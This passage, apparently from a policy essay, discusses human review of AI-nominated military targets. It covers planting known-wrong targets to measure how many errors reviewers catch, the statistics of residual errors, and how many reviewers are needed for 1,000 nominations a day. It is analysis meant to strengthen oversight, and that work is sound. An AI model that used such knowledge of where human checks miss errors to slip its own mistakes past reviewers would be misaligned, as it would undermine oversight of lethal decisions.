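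If reviewers caught 60 of 200 planted mistakes, their catch rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 36%. At that rate, if 10% of the real nominations were wrong and reviewers rejected no correct ones, about 7.2% of the approved targets would still be wrong. The queue also needs some well-established real targets, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

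Planted cases could also keep reviewers alert, since they would find mistakes more often. But these cases test only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and clumsy plants would be easier to spot than real errors. For example, a reviewer who catches every tractor labelled as a tank may still miss a school in an old naval compound.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require proof that AI systems used to apply force make errors no more often than trained human operators, Just Security reports. That is a useful minimum, but it does not limit the number of mistakes. At a 10% error rate, people who nominate 100 targets make 10 mistakes, while software that nominates 1,000 makes 100. Planting targets known to be wrong in the lists would show how many of those mistakes reviewers were likely to catch.

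### Staffing 1,000 reviews a day

If software nominates 1,000 targets a day and each needs 30 minutes of review, reviewing them all takes 500 hours of work. If each reviewer spends eight hours a day reviewing, that requires 63 people on duty every day, or a staff of about 88 working five days a week.

| Arrangement | Reviewer-hours a day | People on duty |
|---|---:|---:|
| One review of each nomination | 500 | 63 |
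| One review, plus 20 planted cases | 510 | 64 |
| One review, plus a second for the most doubtful 10% | 550 | 69 |
| Two independent reviews of each nomination | 1,000 | 125 |

Planted cases are by far the easiest addition. Twenty a day would produce a sample of 200 in ten days. Each reviewer would see only about one every three days, so the unit could learn a lot about its overall performance but very little, at first, about any one person's.

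A large military could provide this many reviewers. The Pentagon once assigned around 200 people to preventing and investigating civilian harm. But far more reviewers would be needed than the 20 people who supposedly did the work of 2,000 with Maven. Even if all 20 did nothing but review, they would have 160 hours a day, enough for 320 careful half-hour reviews or for less than ten minutes on each of 1,000 nominations.

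For fixed sites, staff can do much of this before a war starts. In a week, nine people could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 buildings, and then recheck only those where new images showed a change. Half an hour is enough to notice that a record is ten years old, but finding out what the building is now can take much longer, as analysts discovered with the North Korean records.
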